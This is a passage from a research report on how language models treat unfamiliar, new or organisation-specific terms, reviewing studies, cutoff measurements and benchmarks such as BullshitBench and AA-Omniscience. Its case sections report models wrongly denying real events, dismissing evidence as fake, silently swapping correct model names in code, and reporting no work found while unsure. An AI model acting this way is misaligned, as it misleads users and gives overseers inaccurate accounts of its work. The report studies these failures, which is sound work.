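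Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the gap between the scores leaned further towards answering on the answerable one about 81% of the time. Yet the models still favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small share of each model's parts, typically about 5%. Those in earlier layers increased the tendency to answer, and those in later layers reduced it, often by too little.

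The researchers nearly eliminated needless abstentions by multiplying the output of the answering parts by ten. But multiplying the output of the abstaining parts by a thousand barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer. They had more success with a small add-on that used signals from both groups of parts to decide when to abstain.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which the model declines by default and familiarity overrides that default, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no settled answer and passages that lacked the needed information, and none of these depended on whether a term exists. For unfamiliar terms, Anthropic's account and the Gemma features are more relevant evidence. The newer study mainly adds that a model can answer even when it contains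 a usable signal that it should abstain.

### Why familiarity is a poor test of whether a term is real

Familiar terms usually refer to real things, because people write about the things they have words for. But some invented terms look familiar, and some real ones don't. Jung and Gonen's inventions include the "Dock Hill miners' strike", which is made up of common words and resembles the names of many real strikes. "Thible", a real word for a stick used to stir porridge, resembles very few other words. A model that relied on familiarity might well accept the strike as real and flag "thible" as possibly invented.

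Jung and Gonen found that seven open models accepted invented terms more readily if the wording was more predictable or closer to the real term they came from. The correlations were only about 0.2, so wording explains a small part of what the models did, but the direction was the same in all seven. Someone would still have to test whether models doubt rare real terms more when their parts are unusual.

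Models use more than a term's individual words to judge whether it is real. Gemma's features distinguished "12 Angry Men" from "20 Angry Men", although the titles differ only in the number. This is much easier when the real title is famous, because the model would have no strong memory of the correct number in an obscure film's title to compare with the wrong one.

People can't tell from the wording either. Jung and Gonen asked two fluent English speakers to rate how well-formed 50 invented terms and 10 rare real ones looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. The invented terms averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raters hardly agreed with each other, so the scores don't mean much, but they give no sign that real technical terms look more real than invented ones.

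Sometimes a model replaces an unfamiliar term with a familiar one and doesn't mention it. When asked about the invented term "deathinducing excitation", one model explained the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real. A user who asked about a rare real term could likewise get an accurate explanation of a different term.

A term can also be familiar without naming anything real. Roald Dahl's "snozzberry" is one example, and bixonimania became another once documents about it existed. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used made-up terms, some familiar and some new, to test how consistently 21 open models kept judging true statements to be true. They asked each model whether simple statements were true, false or neither, then asked again after showing it 100 statements that were either from fiction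 ("Snozzberry is a type of berry") or newly invented ("Dostab is a scencer").

Invented statements led models to stop accepting more true statements than statements from fiction did. In the part about word meanings, the typical model stopped accepting 49% or 67% of the true statements it had accepted before, depending on how the researchers had built the invented ones. After statements from fiction, it stopped accepting 34%. Rare words such as "ptomaine" and "nard" recurred among the true statements that 15 of the 21 models stopped accepting, though the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

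The result suggests that a small model's acceptance of a rare word can depend on the rest of the conversation, and that a run of strange words may make it doubt a real one. However, few people put a hundred lines of gibberish before a question, and picking "neither true nor false" is different from denying that a word exists.

### Using a word without being able to define it

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) shows that a model can use a word in a fluent sentence without knowing the word. The researchers studied 27 small models that people compress to run on home computers. Compression stores each parameter less precisely, and the heaviest version tested used about 2.6 bits per parameter instead of 16. At each level of compression, the researchers asked the models to define 429 rare English words and to write sentences containing each one.

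In the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the heaviest compression reduced correct definitions by 20% to 67%. Their ability to use a word in a sentence usually declined far less. Before compression, one version of IBM's Granite model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, it replied that the term "is not recognized as an official English word" and might be a misspelling of "dire". It also wrote, "We decided to take a dirge through Europe."

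The cause of this false alarm is unusually clear, because the model had known the word and denied that it existed when compression damaged what the model had stored. It is a single example, since Singh and colleagues scored whether definitions were right, not how often a model denied that a word existed. The sentence test is also easy to pass, because the prompt supplies the word and the model only has to copy it.

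The small models lost more definitions of rare words than of common ones, and within the rare set, losses were usually greatest for the rarest words. Spelling seems to matter less than one might expect. Models read text in pieces, and a rare word often takes several, but models with a larger stock of pieces kept their definitions hardly any better, while models with more parameters did keep them better.

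Most models above about 3 billion parameters could still define words under the heaviest compression, and the milder compression that many people use by default did no clear harm to models of a billion parameters or more. A leading commercial model is therefore unlikely to lose the meaning of "dirge" through compression. But like the compressed Granite, it could still be able to repeat a much rarer word, such as "thible", in a sentence without being able to say what a thible is for.

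## How do models handle terms that are new or used only inside one organisation?

A model may know little about "thible" because the word seldom appears in its training text. Terms coined after that text was collected don't appear in it at all, and terms used only inside one office usually don't either. Greater size or better recall wouldn't help a model recognise such a term from memory, so its failure to do so is almost no evidence of whether the term exists.

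Some hypothetical figures show why. Suppose a model fails to recognise 10% of the real medicines that were on sale before its training data ended, and 95% of invented medicine names. It is therefore 9.5 times as likely to fail on an invented name as on one of these real ones, so a failure is decent evidence that the name was invented. But the model also fails to recognise about 95% of medicines that regulators approved after the data ended, so a failure doesn't help to distinguish those names from invented ones.

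How much a model should doubt a term it doesn't recognise therefore depends on whether the term could be new or used only inside one organisation. The model can rarely tell this from the term alone, but knowing today's date and where the user came across the term would help.

### A true premise that ChatGPT rejected

In January 2026, three months after the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado won the Nobel Peace Prize, the philosopher Brian Earp saw her win mentioned in a *New York Times* article. He asked ChatGPT 5.2 why she had received the prize, and describes the exchange in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026).

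ChatGPT replied that Machado "did not receive the Nobel Peace Prize" and that Earp was probably thinking of the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize. She did share the Sakharov Prize in 2024, so the reply substituted an older event for the recent one. Earp then pasted in the sentence from the newspaper. ChatGPT called it factually wrong, suggested that the *Times* had confused the two prizes, and recommended a correction. By then Earp had begun to doubt his own memory of the headlines.

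The Machado case involved an event rather than a term. ChatGPT had plenty of information about both Machado and the Nobel, including a list of winners that looked complete and didn't include her. No such list contradicts a brand-new word, so a model may be more likely to answer "I don't know that term." But many new terms belong to a series the model already has information about, such as the next version of a programming library or the next product in a company's range. A model can then repeat the Machado mistake by treating the last item it has stored as the last one that exists. It can also replace the new name with the nearest old one and answer about the wrong thing.

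Earp's case is a single conversation, but a similar one has been reported. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it would not accept that the year was 2025 (Storyboard18, *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, 2025). When he showed it news articles and images from 2025, it dismissed them as fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It accepted the date once it could look online.

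The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a less visible version of the problem. While Gemini 3 was helping to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, a kind of text full of new names, the summary of its reasoning called the material "a purely fictional scenario". The model kept editing, so someone who read only the edited text might never have noticed the doubt. Karpathy and Earp, by contrast, could see the doubt and offered more evidence, but this did little good at first because the model took the evidence to be mistaken or fake.

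Older models were often more cautious than this about news. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to judge claims as true, false or "Unknown". GPT-4o chose "Unknown" for 32.2% of claims about reported events, compared with 4.1% of claims about general knowledge, and its verdicts on events were no better than guesses. The claims went back as far as 2020, so many of the events were probably in the training data, and the figures don't separate new events from older ones.

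### Where a model's knowledge ends

A model could avoid the Machado mistake by inferring that something may have happened after its training data ended. It would need a roughly correct estimate of that end date, which developers call the *cutoff*, but models often get it wrong.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's training cutoff by testing its knowledge of dated news events. It uses 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, that nobody could have answered before the event. One asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A second model scores the answers, and a statistical procedure identifies dates at which the scores fall sharply. The researchers compared those dates with the cutoff stated by the developer and the one the model gave when asked.

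| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 | 67% |
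| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |

Of the 34 models with a measurable drop, more than half gave a date at least six months before the last drop, probably because the training text contains many statements about the cutoffs of earlier models and hardly any about the model in training. *LLM knowledge cutoff dates*, a consultant's guide, reports a related explanation from the makers of the Qwen models, who say they don't train models to identify themselves.

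The problem persists. In *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024, while the consultant's guide lists it as 1 December 2025. The user suspected that OpenAI had quietly substituted another model, but GPT-5.5 misreporting its own cutoff would explain the answer just as well.

For unfamiliar terms, a model's stated training cutoff is probably safer too early than too late, since an early date implies that the model has missed more terms. Llama 3.1 8B gave December 2023, as Meta does, but its scores dropped in March of that year. If the model relied on its stated date, that date would wrongly imply that it should recognise a real term from that summer.

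The cutoff is also somewhat gradual. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of questions about events before February 2023, 46.8% of those about the next 22 months, and nearly all of those about later events. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that these steps come from separate phases of training. Another cause may be that people keep writing about events for years, so any collection of text contains relatively little about the last months it covers. Either way, a model may handle a term coined shortly before its cutoff almost as poorly as a rare one.

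For the last column of the table, the prompt told models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. The results show that many models can admit ignorance when invited to, and that GPT-OSS-120B usually guesses even then, but they don't show what models do without that invitation. The scoring model might also give full marks to a false denial that sounds reasonable. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the date of George Foreman's death, replies that he is still alive as of 2025, although he died in March of that year.

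### Coding assistants that bring back old names

Programmers often run into this problem because software companies keep releasing new versions under new names. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) says that Google's own models "don't know about themselves when they're trained". Schmid and McDonald, both Google engineers, gave several Gemini models 117 requests for code that uses Gemini, and failed any answer that relied on an outdated Google software library. Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.0 Flash each passed 6.8% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose to 96.6% when it was given current names and documentation, so the model could clearly write the code.

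These failures aren't quite false alarms, because a model that picks the old library when the request doesn't mention the new one hasn't doubted anything. It has only used what it saw most often in training. A thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 flash 04-17 is too sticky on Gemini Code Assistant*, describes a case closer to a false alarm. A user complained that Google's coding assistant kept replacing a newer Gemini model's name in the project with an older one, so the user began every new session by checking for unwanted edits. A reply explained that the old name now led to an updated model. The user answered that the assistant was still removing the model the project was supposed to use.

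Here the assistant treated a real name as a mistake without saying so. That makes the error harder to spot than ChatGPT's denial of Machado's prize, which Earp could read and dispute. The user may find out only when the program breaks, or never, if it runs without errors on the wrong model. Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a summary of a conference talk, reports that developers' first programs failed because Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash kept writing the names of models that no longer existed. The speaker estimates that models are released six to twelve months after their data is frozen, so they are already out of date when they come out.

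No one seems to have counted how often assistants replace correct new names. A test that scores only written replies would miss it.

Developers have responded by giving models written instructions. Google's *Gemini API Development Skill* (2026), a file that coding assistants read before they start, tells them "Your knowledge is outdated" and lists the models to use. Anthropic puts similar information in its system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the newest Claude models with the exact names programmers have to type. It also warns that earlier messages may correctly state a different knowledge cutoff, because users can switch models mid-conversation.

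A list like this prevents false alarms only about the names on it. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says that updates to the prompt don't apply to the API, which programmers use to build Claude into their own products, so those programmers have to supply the new names themselves.

Anthropic has also tried broader rules. PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's system prompt updates* quotes one from November 2024, which told Claude never to call events "unverified, rumors, alleged, or inaccurate". Under this rule, Claude may say it doesn't recognise an event from after its training cutoff, but may not deny that it happened. The rule also stops Claude from objecting when a user makes up a recent event, which is a reasonable trade-off when the model can't tell real recent events from invented ones.

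The April 2026 prompt, as shown in the unofficial copy *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, more gently tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would when talking to someone from April. Such a person would expect to have missed a few new names and wouldn't call them fake. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published any measurement of how well either rule works.

### Two unknown abbreviations and an empty result

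Local terms are harder to look up than new ones. In *X-SYNTH*, Raghavan, Nychis and Murty (2026) give an example from a large company's sales department. They were testing a system made by their employer, Workfabric AI. They recorded what five salespeople did on their computers over 25 working days each, then gave parts of the record to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to spot new business opportunities that the salesperson should enter in the company's sales software.

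In one case, an email had a contract attached and the subject line "Create FZ for PO". At this company, "FZ" stands for "Formal Zone", the sales software's name for a new opportunity record, and "PO" means purchase order. The sender was asking for the kind of entry that Claude was supposed to propose.

Claude followed the rest of the exchange but marked both abbreviations as unknown. Its guesses for FZ were a document type, a system or a process step. For PO it listed "purchase order" first, which was right, then "project owner", then something specific to the team. It reported that there were no new leads to file.

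Claude didn't recognise FZ, but it never denied that FZ existed. In a chat, a user could have seen the doubt and cleared it up. Here the doubt stayed in Claude's reasoning. Claude couldn't tell what was being asked for but reported that there was nothing to do, so a sales manager who saw only the output would have no reason to look again.

The word "create" and the attached contract gave Claude good reason to make a guess and label it as one, or at least to ask a question. The set-up may have discouraged both, since Claude was asked for a list of opportunities that could be empty. The example can't show what Claude would have done in a conversation with the seller.

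It is also hard to say how often this happens. Across 302 stretches, 210 of which had led a seller to file an opportunity, Claude found 20 of the real opportunities and proposed 50 false ones. With Workfabric's system picking out relevant past activity, it found 130 and proposed 30 false ones. Raghavan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to company vocabulary, but they also cite the volume of the records and the need to connect events across several days, and they don't separate the three causes. Their headline figure of 90.5% for Claude's false leads doesn't match their counts, which show that 50 of 70 proposals were false, or about 71%.

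### Familiar words with a private meaning

Unlike FZ, many local terms look like ordinary words. The receptionists' "lifeboat" is one, and contracts contain many more. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under that definition, the distributor doesn't have to report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong when it was given the clause without the definition, and right when it was given both.

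In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested how models cope when a document's own definition is out of view. Their most controlled experiment used vocabulary for two fictional organisations, a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms included common words with new meanings, made-up words, and words in their usual sense. Models answered multiple-choice questions about each term, seeing it in use but not its definition.

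| Kind of term | Wrong answers, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The made-up words were the least familiar, yet both models did much better on them than on the redefined common words. A made-up word has no usual meaning to mislead the model, so the model has to rely on the context.

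Wu and Xiao then looked for any sign that a model was unsure when it misread a term. They asked DeepSeek the same questions ten more times, and 93 of its 229 wrong answers came back identical every time. They also checked whether DeepSeek stated less confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For redefined common words, its stated confidence ranked a random pair of one right and one wrong answer correctly 46% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For the other two kinds of term, the various signals they tried ranked such pairs correctly 60% to 72% of the time, which is better but still weak.

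Checking with a second model wouldn't have helped much. DeepSeek also failed on 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the roughly 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

Training a model to question more of the terms it doesn't recognise would therefore have limited benefit. It would produce more questions about FZ, but probably none about "Trademarks". To catch "Trademarks" by doubt alone, the model would have to query ordinary words throughout a contract, which users wouldn't tolerate for long. Capitalisation is a better clue, since contracts usually capitalise the terms they define, but GPT-5.6 Terra gave the wrong answer even though "Trademarks" was capitalised.

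The models lacked information, and mostly used it well when they had it. On a separate set of 1,244 questions that stated a new meaning for a word, GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, but a later version of DeepSeek's model did so only 63.0% of the time. For the fictional organisations, providing the real definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6%. When DeepSeek first wrote its own definition from memory, accuracy rose only to 70.8%, because those definitions corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right answers wrong.

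In real contracts, which were messier, the definitions raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0% and left about half of its errors in place. One reason may be that a definition can refer to another part of the document, such as a blacked-out exhibit. Many systems also never show the model the definition, because they pass on only a few extracts from a long document. When Wu and Xiao tried this with contracts, the extracts included the relevant definition 29% to 44% of the time.

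The contract figures are less reliable than those for the fictional organisations. Models wrote most of the questions and the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 questions from each set, both agreed with the key on 18 of the fictional questions but only 13 of the contract ones. The multiple-choice format also did not let models ask what a term meant. The experiment therefore shows that models misread these words with little sign of uncertainty, but it does not show that they would fail to ask about them in a conversation.

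Technical standards also give everyday words special meanings. In software engineering, for example, "fault", "failure" and "error" mean three different things. These definitions are public, so models have probably seen many of them, yet they often reject them. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked models whether each of 4,618 definitions from an international standard was correct. They also asked about versions with a phrase deleted or some of the words swapped.

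| Model | Correct definitions rejected | Altered definitions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.4% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 66.8% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 67.1% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 83.7% | 96.2% |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning has the best score in the right-hand column mainly because it rejected nearly everything. Ejaz and colleagues also read 50 of each model's wrongful rejections. For five of the six models, at least 86% of the objections rested on a misreading or an invented fault. Most objections from the sixth, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, made sense but held the definition to too strict a standard.

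The wording of the question may have made the models look worse than they are. Ejaz and colleagues used a single prompt, "Is this technical definition correct?", which invites a model to look for faults, much as a request to check a reference does. The prompt as printed has a slot for the definition but no separate slot for the term, and a definition is hard to judge if you don't know what it defines.

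These models doubted definitions, not the existence of terms, but the result matters for local terms because users often have to define those themselves. The GPT models in Wu and Xiao's study almost always used a meaning that the prompt stated as a fact, while the models in Ejaz and colleagues' study often rejected a meaning that the prompt asked them to judge. A receptionist who tells a chatbot that "the lifeboat" is the last appointment of the day will probably get sensible help. If the receptionist instead asks whether that definition is correct, the chatbot may well reject it and give the ordinary meaning, a kind of boat.

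## What do tests that reward doubt leave out?

A chatbot that rejected the receptionists' meaning of "lifeboat" would lose no marks on the best-known tests of whether models doubt enough. Several of those tests contain only nonsense or false claims, so doubt is always the right answer.

### A hundred nonsense questions

The purest example of a test that rewards doubt is BullshitBench, a ranking by Peter Gostev of Arena that rewards models for challenging nonsense. The project page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, lists 100 nonsense prompts, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The prompts use 13 techniques to make nonsense sound respectable, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. Arena describes every question as real terminology in a structure that looks legitimate, so the test is mainly about faulty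 premises and only partly about invented terms.

In a talk reproduced in AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), Gostev gave the example of asking models how much of the variation in how often a team releases software comes from the way its programmers indent their code, and how much from the length of their variable names. Claude Sonnet replied that nobody could meaningfully measure this. Gemini also objected, but then called indentation and variable-name length good indicators of a team's engineering culture and programming languages. Gostev counts Gemini's reply as going along with the nonsense.

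Gemini's reply is easier to defend than Gostev allows. Indentation habits do differ between programming languages, and a statistician could run the calculation, though the result would be close to useless. Whether a question is nonsense is partly a matter of opinion, in this case Gostev's, while whether people use a term is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to check.

Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each reply. Clear pushback earns 2 points, a partial challenge earns 1, and accepting the nonsense earns 0. The final score is the average of the three grades.

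Arena's figures from early 2026 cover 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led, pushing back clearly on 91% of the questions. Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 13%. The project page's latest entry, from 7 May 2026, adds the chat version of GPT-5.5, which pushed back clearly on 34 questions, partially challenged 39 and accepted 27. On the 55 questions in the first version of the test, it pushed back clearly only 8 times, so a score depends a good deal on which nonsense questions the test contains.

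The project page and Arena both describe all 100 questions as nonsense, so the test has no legitimate questions as controls. A program that answered everything with "That question makes no sense" should therefore score about 100%, higher than Claude.

A low score on BullshitBench also doesn't mean that a model rarely raises false alarms. DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 13% suggests that it is credulous, but in Kim and colleagues' test of reference checking it wrongly flagged over four times as many real papers as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which leads BullshitBench. The two tasks are very different, so the contrast doesn't prove much about how either model behaves in general. But someone who used BullshitBench to guess which of the two would wrongly flag more real papers would have guessed wrong.

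### Should a helpful answer to nonsense score zero?

Ashita Orbis' methodology critique, *BullshitBench v2*, quotes the instructions to the judges from the published code. The behaviours that score zero include "Reinterpret the nonsensical terminology as metaphor and then answer", although many users would welcome that kind of reply.

The critique argues that the ranking confuses noticing nonsense with refusing to engage with it. Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 failed replies among 8,000 published ones for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or 6%. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer to a legal question about the "fiduciary intensity" of each paragraph in a board resolution. Gemini wrote that this was "not a standard legal term, but we can define it", then built a scoring system around it, and all three judges gave the answer zero.

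The 6% is rough, because it comes from a phrase search that no one checked by hand. The critique also gives 4.5% for the same phrases in failed replies, without explaining the difference. The true share could be higher, because the search probably missed many objections in the failed replies. It found the phrases in only 32.8% of the replies that passed, though nearly all of those must have objected in some wording.

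The project page has a middle grade for a reply that "flags issues but still engages the bad premise", and GPT-5.5 received it 39 times. The critique therefore goes too far in claiming that a model which notices nonsense and then helps gets the same score as one that never notices. Gemini's answer about fiduciary intensity seems to fit the description of the middle grade, so the judges may be part of the problem. By the critique's count, the Gemini judge gave that grade to 5.2% of replies, compared with 22.3% for the Claude judge and 19.3% for the GPT judge.

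Ashita Orbis first suspected that the Claude judge was favouring Claude, but found it the most neutral of the three. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models about a quarter of a point higher than the other two judges did. Ashita Orbis' companion post, *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, discloses that the analysis relied on Claude Code, which is made by Anthropic, the company whose models top the ranking.

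The critique also attributes the drop in many models' scores with extra reasoning to the scoring. It argues that reasoning makes most models write longer answers, and that the judges penalise an answer that outweighs the objection. Across 25 pairs of configurations, the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was -0.379, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in score changes. Gostev's explanation, that training has taught models to solve whatever they are given, could account for much of the rest.

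One of the critique's examples supports Gostev. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro opened its answer to a nonsensical legal question with "There is zero attributable elasticity" and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent", used several psychological theories to answer it, and got zero. According to the critique, the second answer shows a deeper understanding. That may be true, but a lawyer who read it would think the question was a good one.

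The main defence of the scoring is that a warning protects users only if it appears in the answer. If a patient asks how often to take a made-up treatment, and the model's reasoning identifies it as made up but the answer still gives a schedule, the patient is no safer than if the model had missed the problem. Ashita Orbis accepts this argument and calls the scoring defensible. Gostev saw the same pattern in GPT-5.4, whose reasoning would include one line questioning the premise, followed by 20 paragraphs of attempts to solve the problem.

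The argument works well for doubt that stays in the model's reasoning. It is weaker for the 194 replies, where the phrases were in text that a user would read. How much those phrases matter depends on whether the reader would take in the warning. A reader has a fair chance of taking in a statement that a term isn't standard if it opens the reply, but very little chance if it comes halfway down a scoring system.

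The rule about metaphors is the bigger worry for real terms, because many of them began as metaphors from another field. "Technical debt" borrows a word from finance to describe the extra work that quick fixes in software cause later. To a model that had never seen the phrase, it might look much like BullshitBench's invented "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" for databases, which borrows a word for part of the stomach. Reading the phrase as a metaphor and answering would be right only for "technical debt".

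The receptionists' "lifeboat" is also a metaphor. Training a model to do well on this test could discourage it from reading terms as metaphors, though new and local terms often need to be read that way. A guess labelled as a guess would probably get half marks at best.

### An early test that mixed real and invented terms

An older test avoids the worst of these problems. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024), in *HypoTermQA*, had GPT-3.5 make up 50 terms for each of 20 popular topics. They searched Google for each exact phrase and discarded the 210 of 1,000 that returned any results. They paired the remaining terms with similar real ones that had their own Wikipedia articles. For example, they paired the invented "turbo-jump dribble" with "alley-oop", a basketball play.

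Each of the 19,508 questions is meant to contain two terms. In about a third of the questions, one term is invented and the other is real. In the rest, both are real. To pass a mixed question, a model has to doubt the invented term and use the real one in its Wikipedia sense. A model that doubted every term or accepted every term would score zero on the mixed questions.

The two main models in the study, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, are now obsolete. Each passed fewer than 6% of the mixed questions. On questions where both terms were real, GPT-3.5 denied that a term existed or used it in the wrong sense 21.7% of the time, and Llama 2 did so 29.76%  of the time.

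Those percentages would be more useful if they covered denial alone. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel labeled denial and non-recognition separately. When the term was real, they counted denial as a hallucination (a confident false statement) and non-recognition as an irrelevant answer. But their hallucination total also includes misuse, and their irrelevant-answer total also includes replies that never mentioned the term.

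Some of the real pairs also made strange questions. Matching terms by title paired "turbo-jump dribble" with the song "Jump, Jive an' Wail". A model might reasonably object to a question that connects a song with a basketball move, even though both exist. Every real term also had a Wikipedia article, so the test contains no words known only to one office, and probably few as obscure as "thible".

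### What does a "hallucination rate" count?

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a widely quoted hallucination rate. The rate comes from a test described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics. One asks for the heating value of coal coke. Every question has a right answer, and the prompt tells models that declining is better than being wrong.

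The hallucination rate is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. Its actual definition is:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

The rate excludes questions that a model answered fully correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to the rest.

In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at high reasoning got 39 of every 100 questions right. Its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49 of the other 61. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 right, but its rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22 of the other 84. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers mostly because it declined to answer more often.

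Jackson and colleagues also calculate an overall score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A model that declined every question would score 0. They acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

A model that declined every question would no longer rank near the top. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an October revision, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting with a score of 67 and 79% of answers correct. Those figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate must be above 50%.

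Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning and Gemini 4 Argon at high reasoning have the lowest rates in the same ranking, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. In an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the similarly tiny MiniCPM5-1B ranked first at 1%. A model that small can't store many of these facts, so it must have declined most of the questions. By this measure it still looks far more reliable than Fable 5.2, which could answer about four questions in five.

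A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't show that a model rarely raises false alarms. Declining to answer because it doesn't recognise a real drug or statute lowers a model's hallucination rate. The grading has no separate category for denying that the statute exists, so a flat denial would probably count as wrong because it contradicts the reference answer. If so, a rate of 4% rules out frequent denials, but the model could still fail to recognise almost any number of real terms.

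Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong, so it can't have declined more than about 9%. Even then, a refusal might mean that the model recognised the subject but couldn't produce the number.

The test also barely covers new or local terms. Its questions come from authoritative publications, and fewer than 2% of the questions in the 2025 version concerned information first made public that year.

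### Invented names can become real

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 false premises with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and tested eight models on them. They asked about each premise directly, then placed it inside a routine task, such as writing a thesis paragraph of about 50 words with no extra explanation. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises when asked about them directly and 10.0% inside tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correction rate fell from 99.0% to 68.3%.

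The drop is partly due to how failures were counted. The researchers tried up to ten task versions of each premise and counted a failure if the model went along with the premise in even one of them. In a separate experiment that combined all the kinds of task wording, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the premises, still far more than the 0.7% it accepted without the task.

One item on the list, a request to compare "Gemini 4.5" with "GPT-6.5", matters more to this report's question than the totals. According to the answer key, neither version exists. That was true when the researchers queried the models, between January and March 2026. But by autumn, Artificial Analysis was ranking GPT-6 Astra and the two Gemini 4 models, so an ordinary product launch could make either name real.

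If that happens, the test will mark the right answer wrong. The judging model receives a note on what is false about each premise and checks whether the reply addresses it, without looking anything up. It would therefore keep rewarding models for denying that two real products exist.

Other premises in the set will stay false. One refers to a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and later events can't make that true because the claim specifies the year. But a premise that gives a version number without a date could become true, and so could one about a university's "current" president, another of the examples.

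The Gemini question had a problem even while its label was correct. The scoring gives full credit both for saying that Gemini 4.5 does not exist and for saying that the claim can't be verified, but only the second reply would still be true after a launch. The first is the same kind of claim that ChatGPT made when it denied Machado's prize.

The premise set includes 39 items with fictional versions. Qwen3.5-9B had the most trouble with these, fully accepting 26 of 38 inside tasks (68.4%), compared with 28.2% of premises that credited an achievement to the wrong person or cause. Chen, Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to the pressure of the task, but both groups were under the same pressure, so it can't fully explain the gap between them. A plausible next version number may give a model fewer grounds for rejection than a false claim about Einstein.

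HypoTermQA has the same weakness, though its wording is more careful. Its opening example is a question about the "Wolf" language model and Platypus, a real one, and the paper notes that Wolf did not exist at the time of writing. Developers have already named models after llamas and orcas, so a real model could well be named Wolf later.

Publishing a list of invented terms can also make it less useful as a test, because later models may train on it. A model that recognises "turbo-jump dribble" from a 2024 test would be right to call it invented, but its answer would not be evidence of how it treats invented terms it has never seen.

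### How to build a fairer test

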